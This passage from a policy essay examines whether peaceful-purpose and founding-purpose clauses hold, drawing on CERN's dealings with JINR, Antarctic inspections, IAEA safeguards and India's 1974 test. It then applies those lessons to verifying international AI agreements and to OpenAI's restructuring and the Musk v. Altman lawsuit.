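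The managers were stricter with the protesters. Between a quarter and a third of the staff signed a petition against the American bombing, and a Council committee blocked its publication. Hof and colleagues trace this to 1955 staff rules requiring the director-general's approval for political activity. In the committee, the West German delegate cited the Convention's rule that staff duties are "exclusively international in character". CERN's management took "science for peace" to mean political neutrality rather than a reason to oppose a war.

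### The antimatter dispute

In the 1980s a small Geneva group, the Independent Scientific Research Institute, warned that armies might use CERN's work on antimatter. Antimatter particles are counterparts of ordinary ones, and when the two meet they destroy each other and release a great deal of energy. Critics feared that American physicists would trap antiprotons at CERN and take them back to Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The institute's studies prompted a 1987 dossier, *Antimatter Technology for Military Purposes*, to which many physicists contributed responses, at least ten of them anonymously.

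André Gsponer, the institute's best-known member, kept up the warning in *Antimatter underestimated* (Gsponer and Hurni, 2005), which argued that billionths or millionths of a gram of antimatter could have military uses, such as triggering a large thermonuclear explosion. CERN's Rolf Landua replied to such fears that "we do not have to worry about military applications", because only about a billionth of the energy used in production ends up as antimatter (Live Science, *Will Antimatter Destroy the World?*).

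Landua was answering a Dan Brown novel's idea of a bomb containing a whole gram of antimatter. His argument against that is overwhelming, but it is weaker against Gsponer. At an efficiency of one in a billion, making a millionth of a gram would take about 25 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's electricity for a small European country. A billionth of a gram would take 25 million kilowatt-hours, which a rich government could afford. Catching and storing the antimatter would also be enormously difficult, and no army is known to have built such a weapon.

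Even if Gsponer was right about the physics, CERN was probably not in breach. The Convention forbids work *for* military requirements, so the clause depends on the purpose of the work, and almost any basic research passes that test. A physicist who traps antiprotons to compare their mass with that of protons is not working for an army, even if a weapons laboratory later uses the method. A visitor from Los Alamos would have been a harder case under the fence rule, because the answer would have depended on which side of the fence he worked on at home.

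### Russia and the institute at Dubna

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council had to apply its principles to a major partner. On 8 March 2022 it condemned the invasion, suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new collaborations with Russian institutions. Its resolution begins with the ban on military work (CERN, 2022), but the Council based the condemnation on the UN Charter and did not accuse Russian physicists of working for the army. It let the agreements with Belarus and Russia expire in 2024, which affected more than 400 researchers. Altmann's group opposed this, partly because CERN's only earlier exclusion, of Serbia and Montenegro in 1993, had followed a binding decision of the UN Security Council.

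CERN kept one link, with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, which began in 1956 as the socialist countries' counterpart to CERN. JINR's charter also has a peaceful-purposes clause, which allows its results to be used only for peaceful purposes. JINR is formally international, but Russia pays over 80 per cent of the budget and about 93 per cent of the staff are Russian.

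Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments, is JINR's most persistent critic. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) describes JINR as part of the local arms industry. Raduga, which designs the cruise missiles that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, is across the Volga from the institute. JINR and Raduga have sat on a joint board of local employers since the early 1990s. JINR scientists teach at the local university, which supplies engineers to the arms companies, and the institute has worked on drone engines with a Russian conglomerate.

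Much of her evidence comes from documents that JINR and its neighbours published, so it is hard to dismiss as propaganda. The evidence is strongest on training and shared projects, but it does not show that anything learned at CERN went into a particular missile. A JINR spokesperson told Physics World that nobody in the administration could comment (*Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts*, 2026).

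In CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council had noted JINR's close ties to the Russian government. It had also suspended exchanges of money, materials and staff. But the agreement would renew for five years in January 2025 unless one side gave six months' notice, so the Council had to decide by the summer of 2024. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the Council, argued that JINR's research was not exclusively peaceful because some of it had military uses. Days before the vote, Vladimir Putin visited Dubna and praised joint work by science and industry as crucial to Russia's security.

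The motion to end the agreement failed to reach the two-thirds majority it needed. Only Hungary clearly opposed it, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, so the many abstentions decided the outcome. A Hungarian delegate called it the continuation of a collaboration that worked well. CERN's spokesperson answered the military allegations only in general terms, saying that CERN and its collaborations did peaceful research and that relations with JINR were now symbolic. But in April 2026 Physics World still counted 321 JINR scientists associated with CERN, which suggests the relationship was more than symbolic.

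Whether the agreement breaches the Convention depends partly on which official text one reads. Under the English text, CERN must have "no concern with" military work, which could cover helping a partner that does such work. The equally authoritative French text requires only that CERN refrain from activity for military purposes, which allows joint research on particles even if the partner also trains missile engineers. Ellis finds the French clearer, but his account of CERN turning away partners fits the English better. Lawyers handle such differences by looking for the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose, and here that could support either side.

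A court is unlikely to settle the question, because only full members can bring a case and Ukraine is an associate member. A full member would have to sue its partners over an agreement that most of them declined to either defend or end.

Ellis's stories and the Dubna vote together suggest that CERN applies the clause most strictly when it has little to lose by refusing a partner. One missile project was enough to stop talks with a new partner, but despite far more extensive allegations, CERN kept working with an old partner that supplied hundreds of scientists.

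### Was the clause ever under load?

The main reason to credit the subject is that none of these disputes involved a member government that wanted CERN itself to do military work. CERN used the clause to turn away outsiders and restrict licensees, but apparently never needed it to stop the people who controlled the budget. ESA's members did eventually want such work, and they reinterpreted ESA's clause.

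Supporters of the clause can reply that the field appeared to have military potential in 1953. Schweber (2007), in *Defending against nuclear weapons*, recounts how the American physicist Robert Wilson proposed using mobile accelerators as a countermeasure against atomic weapons. Wilson's inspiration was a new method of focusing particle beams, which CERN's planners also adopted for their largest machine. Cold War governments also funded high-energy physics generously. The founders could not rule out military interest in the laboratory's work, so the ban had a practical purpose.

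Still, nobody deployed Wilson's machines. In 1969, as director of the laboratory now called Fermilab, he told the US Congress that its new accelerator had nothing directly to do with defending the country. Fermilab does much the same physics as CERN and has also published its results and stayed essentially civilian, without a treaty requiring it to. This is good evidence that the subject kept CERN civilian and open, though Fermilab could leave military research to the weapons laboratories the same government ran elsewhere.

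DESY, a German accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, suggests that the clause matters. Its guiding principles commit it to peaceful research, but no treaty protects them. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion on whether to allow military work, and opponents started a petition. The European Commission had called for more dual-use research that January, and in 2025 it said that some of its innovation funds would invest in dual-use technology. CERN faced the same political climate, but the debate concerned partners such as DESY more than CERN itself. CERN's stronger clause may explain the difference, but the subject may matter too, because DESY also runs powerful X-ray sources for studying materials, which are more useful to industry and armies than particle collisions.

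If Hryn'ova is right, neither a peaceful-purposes clause nor a largely scientific programme was enough to keep JINR away from the arms industry around it. One government pays most of JINR's bills, whereas no member of CERN has comparable control, and a member government that wanted weapons research could do it at home without having to persuade the others.

Old Council papers could help answer this question if they record whether CERN's lawyers ever cited Article II to stop work proposed by a defence ministry. A better test may be coming, because CERN is planning a much larger collider that will need a lot of money. If CERN refused dual-use funds that it badly needed and that most members wanted it to accept, that would be the strongest evidence yet that the clause binds.

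The evidence so far suggests that CERN stayed civilian and open mostly because of its subject. But the charter deserves some credit too, because the founders chose that subject and wrote it into the same article as the ban on military work. The list of permitted activities also kept CERN from growing, as the centre at Karlsruhe did, into a general research centre with laboratories that an army might want.

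### How far AI is from particle physics

Frontier AI has much greater military value than particle physics. Armed forces already buy general-purpose models, as Google's contract with the Pentagon shows, while a discovery at CERN may have no practical use for decades. A clause like CERN's would come under pressure as soon as an AI institution adopted it.

It would also be harder to apply. LERU's *Defence Research in European Universities*, a paper by a league of research universities, argues that categorical bans "become incoherent" when the same AI research serves transport, hospital robots and weapons guidance. CERN's wording avoids part of this objection because it bans work done for an army but not knowledge that an army might find useful. But LERU also doubts that the source of funding is a principled boundary, since a laboratory could refuse a defence ministry's grant and do identical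 work for a civilian agency. That seldom matters in particle physics but would come up constantly in AI, because a model trained to repair software can also find flaws in an enemy's software.

The duty to publish would also cost an AI company more than it costs CERN. CERN gives up little income by publishing, because nobody can sell a measurement of the Higgs boson, but an AI company that published its weights would be giving away its main product. Any army with enough computers could then run the model, so a founder who copied both of CERN's duties, to publish and to avoid military work, would soon have to choose between them.

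## Does inspection make a peaceful-purposes promise hold? Antarctica and nuclear energy

CERN's managers apply the laboratory's ban on military work themselves, and no outsider has a right to inspect. The Antarctic Treaty and the IAEA Statute both provide for inspectors. In Antarctica rival governments send them, while the IAEA employs its own.

### Antarctica: any voting member may inspect any station

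The Antarctic Treaty's exception for soldiers who support research was hard to avoid in 1959, because navies and air forces had many of the ships and aircraft that could reach the continent. It also means that inspectors cannot treat the presence of soldiers at a station as a breach in itself.

Any state whose Antarctic research is substantial enough to earn it a vote, known as a consultative party, may send its own nationals to inspect any station without asking permission. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, by the former State Department official William Muntean, traces this right to the Korean War. The United States had struggled to inspect jointly with other countries there, so it insisted on a right to inspect alone in Antarctica.

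The parties must also announce their expeditions, stations and any military personnel or equipment in advance, and exchange research plans and results as far as feasible. These disclosures help inspectors, who can ask about equipment that does not fit a station's stated research.

New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations, and the United States inspected Soviet stations the next year. According to CSIS, the treaty's secretariat had counted 60 inspections by February 2020, including 17 by the United States and two by China. The Australian Antarctic Program reports that Australia carried out another in December 2023.

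Muntean mentions no inspection that found a military breach. He led an American team that visited three stations in 2020, including one that China was building on Inexpressible Island. The team found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, though it met military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations. An Australian team that inspected six sites the same season had full access and judged everything it saw compliant, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*.

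This record offers only limited reassurance. Muntean's team gave about 36 hours' notice, and Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, note that most stations get some warning for safety reasons. Thirty-six hours is enough time to hide something the size of a crate, though not a radar. Inspectors have never visited some facilities, and the Australians who reached Russia's Molodezhnaya station in 2020 were the first to inspect it on the ground since 1983.

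Inspection teams may not be looking very hard for military equipment either. In the *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (Netherlands, United States and Korea (ROK), 2017), several governments describe a good team as one with an environmental expert, an operations manager, a scientist and a policy or legal expert. Muntean's team, however, did include national security specialists.

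Advance notice works worse than inspection. Only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed a report every year in the decade to 2023, and China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any party reports its military personnel and equipment or its future research plans, although the treaty requires both. An inspector who found a breach could publish the finding and raise it at the parties' annual meeting. But the parties decide by consensus there, so the accused state could block a response.

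### The dispute over satellite antennas

The main current argument is about satellite ground stations. Pincus and Marsh (2026) explain in *The Road to Space Runs through the Poles* that satellites in polar orbits converge near the poles, so an Antarctic antenna can contact many of them every day. Qinling, the Chinese station that Muntean inspected, opened in 2024 and has such an antenna. The Soufan Center (2026) cites a Pentagon assessment that China's four older stations can serve as reference stations for BeiDou, the Chinese equivalent of GPS. Like other navigation systems, BeiDou has both civilian and military uses.

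In its 2023 report, quoted in *New Memorandum Elaborates U.S. Engagement in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2024), the Pentagon called the equipment "allowable under the Antarctic Treaty" but warned that it could help China's armed forces collect signals intelligence over Australia and New Zealand. China's foreign ministry said that Qinling fully complied with international rules, which could be true even if the equipment helped collect such intelligence.

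Suspicion of China rests partly on what its military writes. The German Marshall Fund's *Polar Apposites* quotes a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University that called "military-civilian mixing" the main way for great powers to establish a military presence at the poles. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) describes Chinese research facilities as important to the space rivalry with the United States.

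But other countries have similar equipment. Norway runs a civilian ground station in Antarctica, and Russia has reportedly built one at its Progress base. Russia makes a similar accusation against Norway over antennas on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago where another treaty restricts military activity. Inspectors who photograph an antenna still cannot trace everyone who uses its data.

### Did armies want Antarctica?

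As with CERN, the rule may have held because armies had little use for what it prohibited. Antarctica is remote and expensive to supply, and governments usually had easier places from which to threaten each other.

In 1959, people worried that Antarctica would be used for military purposes. Beck quotes a New York Times warning that the Soviet Union might turn the region into "a kind of Antarctic Albania", with launching pads that could threaten the whole Southern Hemisphere. Britain, Argentina and Chile had overlapping territorial claims, and CSIS describes a growing possibility of violence among them. The treaty froze all claims, so the seven claimant states could no longer keep foreign forces out of land they considered theirs, and they insisted on the military ban in return.

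Those governments seem to have feared each other's bases more than they wanted their own. A ban is easy to keep under those conditions, and inspection reassured each government that the others were keeping it. American officials said so at the time. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the first American inspection team to remember that every country in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. The chief American negotiator hoped the inspections would be practice for disarmament agreements with Moscow. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) finds that the treaty broadly inspired later arms-control proposals, but that regional differences hindered them.

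Satellite antennas are a harder test because armies want what they provide, and so far the treaty has not kept the antennas out. Their value in Antarctica may be falling anyway. The Lowy Institute points out that BeiDou now has more stations in Africa and South America and depends less on Antarctica for accuracy. Low military value probably explains more of the treaty's success than inspection does.

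### How nuclear inspection works

Armies did have a use for nuclear material. The IAEA's Statute requires the Agency only to try, "so far as it is able", to keep its own help out of military work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended inspection much further by requiring every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all its nuclear material.

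The standard procedure runs as follows:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the Agency the design of each facility that holds any.
2. Operators record what enters, leaves or gets lost in processing, and the state reports the totals.
3. Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh and sample material, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.
4. The Agency compares the results with the declaration. It aims to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb has gone missing, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.
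5. If something is wrong and the state cannot explain it, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and tell it to put things right.
6. The Board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The Agency can withdraw its own help, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

The model agreement for these inspections, from the early 1970s, solves a problem that lawyers at ESA and Inmarsat could not. It defines the aim as detecting the diversion of material for weapons, for other explosives "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to prove what a government intended. An unexplained loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough to start the process.

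In the same agreement, negotiators replaced the Statute's broad ban on military purposes with a narrower one that inspectors could check. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that involves no explosive, such as a submarine reactor, once it has made arrangements with the Agency.

### North Korea and Iraq

In North Korea the inspection procedure worked as designed, at least until the case reached the Security Council. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, all in one operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the equipment. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can estimate when a sample was purified. The results pointed to separations in at least three different years.

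The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit two North Korean sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. On 1 April 1993, less than a year after the first inspection, the Agency's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

The Council then passed a resolution urging North Korea to cooperate, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme for some years, then collapsed. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had detected a false declaration from tiny samples of material, but they could not make anyone act on it.

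Inspection failed in the opposite way in Iraq. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared uranium in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme elsewhere on the site. Routine inspections covered only places with declared material, and the Agency did not use its power to ask for more. The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Council gave inspectors far wider access.

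In 1997 the Agency introduced an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. But each state decides whether to accept it, so the governments with the most to hide can refuse.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

In April 1956, before the IAEA existed, Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as development aid. The reactor, later called Cirus, started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay. It ran on natural uranium and needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to sustain the reaction. The United States sold India about 19 tonnes of heavy water. Reactors of this type produce plutonium well suited to bombs.

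India promised Canada that the reactor and its products would be "employed for peaceful purposes only". The American contract limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Neither document defined "peaceful" or gave the supplier a right to inspect. In 1964 India finished a plant at Trombay that could separate plutonium from the spent fuel.

The word "peaceful" was more ambiguous than it now seems. In 1957 the United States began Project Plowshare to study whether nuclear explosions could dig harbours and release natural gas. The Soviet Union used a nuclear explosion in 1965 to make a reservoir. The NPT, which India refused to sign, provided for sharing the benefits of "peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". An Indian lawyer could therefore argue in good faith that such an explosion was a peaceful use.

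Both suppliers anticipated the problem. In November 1970 the United States told India that it would regard using Cirus plutonium in any nuclear explosive as a breach of the heavy-water contract. In October 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to Indira Gandhi that using material from Canadian-supplied reactors for an explosive would force Canada to reassess all its nuclear cooperation with India. Gandhi replied that the obligations could not be "unilaterally varied" and that there was no need to interpret them for "a hypothetical contingency".

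She had a legal point, because one party cannot normally change an agreement by announcing fifteen years later what it means. The United States likewise could not redefine "peaceful" for everyone in space. But her refusal to rule out an explosive was a fairly clear warning. Canada continued its cooperation and had no inspectors to send.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from Cirus. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, told the Press Trust of India in 1997 that it had been a bomb and "not all that peaceful".

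Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, after talks on stricter terms failed. The United States responded much more mildly. The State Department at first suggested that the original heavy water had leaked away and been replaced by then, but in 1976 it conceded that some had probably still been in the reactor. The United States kept sending uranium to India's Tarapur power station for several years.

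Tarapur also provides the closest thing to a comparison between inspected and uninspected reactors. The IAEA inspected Tarapur and the power reactor that Canada had supplied in Rajasthan, but nobody could inspect Cirus, the reactor from which India took its plutonium. This suggests that inspection may have made a difference, but Cirus was also the oldest of the three and the best suited to making plutonium, so India might have chosen it anyway.

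### Closing the gap by ignoring the motive

After the test, governments stopped trying to distinguish a peaceful explosive from a warlike one. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, require a buyer's government to give assurances "explicitly excluding uses which would result in any nuclear explosive device". The NPT of 1968 had already used similar wording for its members, so its drafters had understood the problem. The guidelines extended the restriction to buyers outside the treaty.

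The change to banning all nuclear explosives worked because a bomb and a device for digging a harbour are physically almost the same. It also deprived hardly anyone of a technology they needed, since Project Plowshare had produced no commercial use by the time it ended in 1977.

The penalties were less durable than the definition. In 1992 the suppliers agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, which India did not. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from that condition. India had agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to inspectors and to shut Cirus, which closed in 2010. Canada signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement with India that year. The exemption brought more reactors under inspection, but India kept its weapons and regained access to foreign suppliers.

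### What an inspector could count in AI

Inspection works only if inspectors have something to see or count and can get access to it, and if discrepancies have consequences. Antarctic inspectors have excellent access but little to count and almost no power to punish violations. In North Korea, the IAEA had material to count and enough access to expose a false declaration, but the UN Security Council imposed no serious consequence. India's Cirus reactor had plenty of material to count, but no inspectors had access to it.

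AI offers a good deal to count at the level of hardware:

| What an inspector might check | Can anyone count or see it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Yes, large ones have visible buildings, cooling and power lines | Smaller sites look like ordinary ones |
| Advanced chips | Yes, few companies make them | Many owners bought theirs before any register existed |
| Training runs | Partly, from records of chip use | An owner could split up a run or label it as other work |
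| Model weights | Hardly | A thief can copy them and leave the original in place |
| Purpose of a given use | No | The same chips and model can serve a hospital or an army |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Using several methods at once would help, since a government might defeat one without defeating the rest. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance without exposing all their secrets, but that much of the technology still needs to be built and tested against people trying to cheat.

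*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states ban training runs above a million billion billion operations and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Both limits depend on size, so an inspector would not have to judge what a run was for. Governments took the same approach to nuclear explosives. Applying it to AI would likely mean giving up far more benefits, because large training runs produce the models that hospitals and businesses want as well as the ones that worry governments.

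An AI agreement could borrow the nuclear idea of "purposes unknown" by requiring each large data centre to account for its computing time and treating any big unexplained share as a problem in itself. That might expose a secret training run, but it would not show whether a declared model running on declared chips was planning deliveries or choosing targets.

Model weights weaken the comparison further. Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium from a store leaves less than the records show, but copying a model leaves nothing missing. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so an army could use a copy on equipment too small for inspectors to notice.

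A promise to keep AI out of military work is therefore closer to the dispute over Antarctic antennas than to plutonium accounting. An AI company could make its promise easier to check by committing to something visible, such as not installing its models on closed military networks. An auditor with access to the company's contracts and delivery records could look for violations without having to decide what "peaceful" means. However, the promise would not cover an army that used the public service through a contractor, and it would rule out harmless work such as translating repair manuals.

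## Can company law hold an AI lab to its founding purpose?

Company law provides no inspectors to check whether an AI company keeps to its founding purpose, so somebody with a legal right to object has to notice any drift, care enough to act and pay for lawyers. Very few people have that right, and who has it depends on whether the company is a charity or a business. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a charity, then set up a business within it, and is now a charity that controls a public benefit corporation. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has always been a business, but it created a separate trust to protect its purpose.

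### What OpenAI promised, and where

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It stated its purpose in several documents, and the certificate of incorporation had the most legal force.

| Document | Benefit | Safety | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, December 2015 | AI "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | Only in passing | Researchers "strongly encouraged to publish", patents shared |
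| Certificate of incorporation, December 2015 | Technology that "will benefit the public" | No mention | "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" |
| Charter, April 2018 | "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | Publishes most research for now, but expects to publish less |
| Mission line in tax filings | Benefit to humanity, in varying words | "safely benefits humanity" for 2022 and 2023, gone for 2024 | "openly share our plans and capabilities" at first, gone for 2018 |

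OpenAI was more emphatic when it told the Internal Revenue Service in 2016 that regularly making its research public was "central to the mission", according to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it would release software under open-source licences.

OpenAI's original certificate was weaker because its sentence on open source required only an effort ("seek to") and let the board decide when the promise applied ("when applicable"). The board could also change the wording without asking shareholders, because a nonprofit has none. In 2020 OpenAI restated the certificate around a new purpose, ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and left out the sentence on open source. Unless an attorney general steps in, a charity like this can change its certificate much more easily than an ordinary company can.

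In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 filing, it dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Critics took this as a sign of changed priorities, and it may be one, though the shorter version closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter and the 2020 certificate. A mission line on a tax form does not by itself limit what a charity may do.

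### What "open" turned out to mean

In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued it.

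The email does not quite contradict what OpenAI told the tax authorities that year, because OpenAI was sharing its research at the time. But a donor or official who read "central to the mission" was unlikely to guess that the founders saw openness as temporary.

OpenAI made the plan public in its 2018 Charter, writing that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. It acted on this in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because people might misuse it to produce deceptive text at scale. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

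The GPT-4 release is harder to reconcile with the Charter. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method from its March 2023 technical report, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. The Charter had not mentioned competition as a reason to publish less. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was then the more important reason, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

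In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Neither was its best model, and OpenAI did not release their training data. No court or regulator had asked for the release. By then Chinese companies were giving away strong models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI became more closed when competition made secrecy valuable and slightly more open when competitors gave their models away, and its 2015 promise seems to have had little to do with either decision.

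### A board with the power to say no

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. On 17 November 2023 that board used its strongest power and fired CEO Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2026) recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

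Nobody had found a legal flaw in the decision. The board had the votes, and no investor could overrule it. The board lost because the employees who built the models were ready to resign, which a charter cannot prevent.

It is less clear that the board was defending OpenAI's purpose. Safety concerns reportedly played a part, but Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. The directors also explained their decision poorly. If they had given staff a specific safety reason, more might have supported the board.

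### What two attorneys general secured

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October. Under Delaware law her office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

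A coalition that included former OpenAI employees urged both attorneys general to block the plan. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, it warned that they would lose their power to protect the public, because they supervise charities and the new company would not be one.

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most contested part of its plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office that the nonprofit would keep control and also be a large shareholder. In a second letter, the Not For Private Gain coalition objected that directors of the new company would have no primary duty to put the mission "above all else". OpenAI had imposed that duty in the existing subsidiary's operating agreement, but a public benefit corporation has it only if the founders add it to the certificate of incorporation.

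The restructuring went through on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, in which the Foundation holds about a quarter of the shares. Jennings announced that she would not object, in return for several commitments:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the Foundation and must use the principles of the 2018 Charter to carry it out.
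- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

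The third commitment gave the coalition part of what it had asked for. But someone has to decide which issues count as "safety and security", and directors who regard a launch date or a price cut as an ordinary business matter can weigh profit against the mission. The Foundation is also less independent than it looks. Within a year it needed only two directors who did not also sit on the company's board, so all the others could be supervising themselves.

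The attorneys general did not secure a separate commitment to openness. The company must follow the Charter's principles, but OpenAI said in the Charter that it would publish less. The attorneys general also accepted the removal of the caps on investors' returns, although everything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit.

Both attorneys general kept some power. In Bonta's signed memorandum of agreement, the California Department of Justice (2025) records that he has "primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts" and for ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation, including out-of-state charities with assets in California. If the Foundation stopped using its control for the mission, either attorney general could take it to court. Neither has the same general authority over how the company's directors balance profit and purpose, so they would have to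 act mainly through the Foundation or the specific promises OpenAI made. Both are also elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

OpenAI is the best example so far of public officials using an AI company's founding purpose to change its plans. Its leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control, but the nonprofit kept it. The officials negotiated this result without a judge, so nobody knows whether a court would have stopped the original plan.

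### Musk v. Altman

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, in a federal court in California. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. Charitable trust law requires people who accept money for a stated charitable purpose to use it for that purpose, and the donor or the public authorities may be able to sue if they don't. If Musk was right, the promises attached to his donations would still restrict what OpenAI did with the money, whatever the board later wrote in its certificate.

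Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had known of plans for a for-profit, had wanted control for himself and had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury decided the case on the first question on its form, whether Musk had sued within the three-year limit. OpenAI argued that the three years had begun long before he sued, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, by his account, the limits on profit were removed. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was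 advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive." The jurors ruled on Musk's delay in suing, but they did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust, whether openness was one of its terms, or whether building an $800 billion business had breached it. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Molo, planned to appeal. An appeal would have to resolve the timing issue before any court reached those questions.

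The case also shows why private lawsuits are an unreliable way to protect a charity. Few people give an AI lab as much as the $38 million Musk gave, and he was running a competitor when he sued. His damages expert had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations. Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, but he also wanted Altman off the board. California gives its attorney general, Bonta, ten years to bring this kind of claim, so the timing defence would be weaker against him. But Bonta has little reason to sue because he has just signed an agreement with OpenAI.

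### Who may sue, and who can drop the purpose

Outsiders have even less power to enforce the purpose of a public benefit corporation than that of a charity. Under Delaware's statute, directors must balance profit, the named benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. But they owe no enforceable duty to those people or to the intended beneficiaries. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

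Winning would be difficult too. The court must accept a decision by informed, disinterested directors unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. An AI company could probably meet this standard whether it released a risky model early, arguing that people needed its medical advice, or held it back, arguing that they needed protection.

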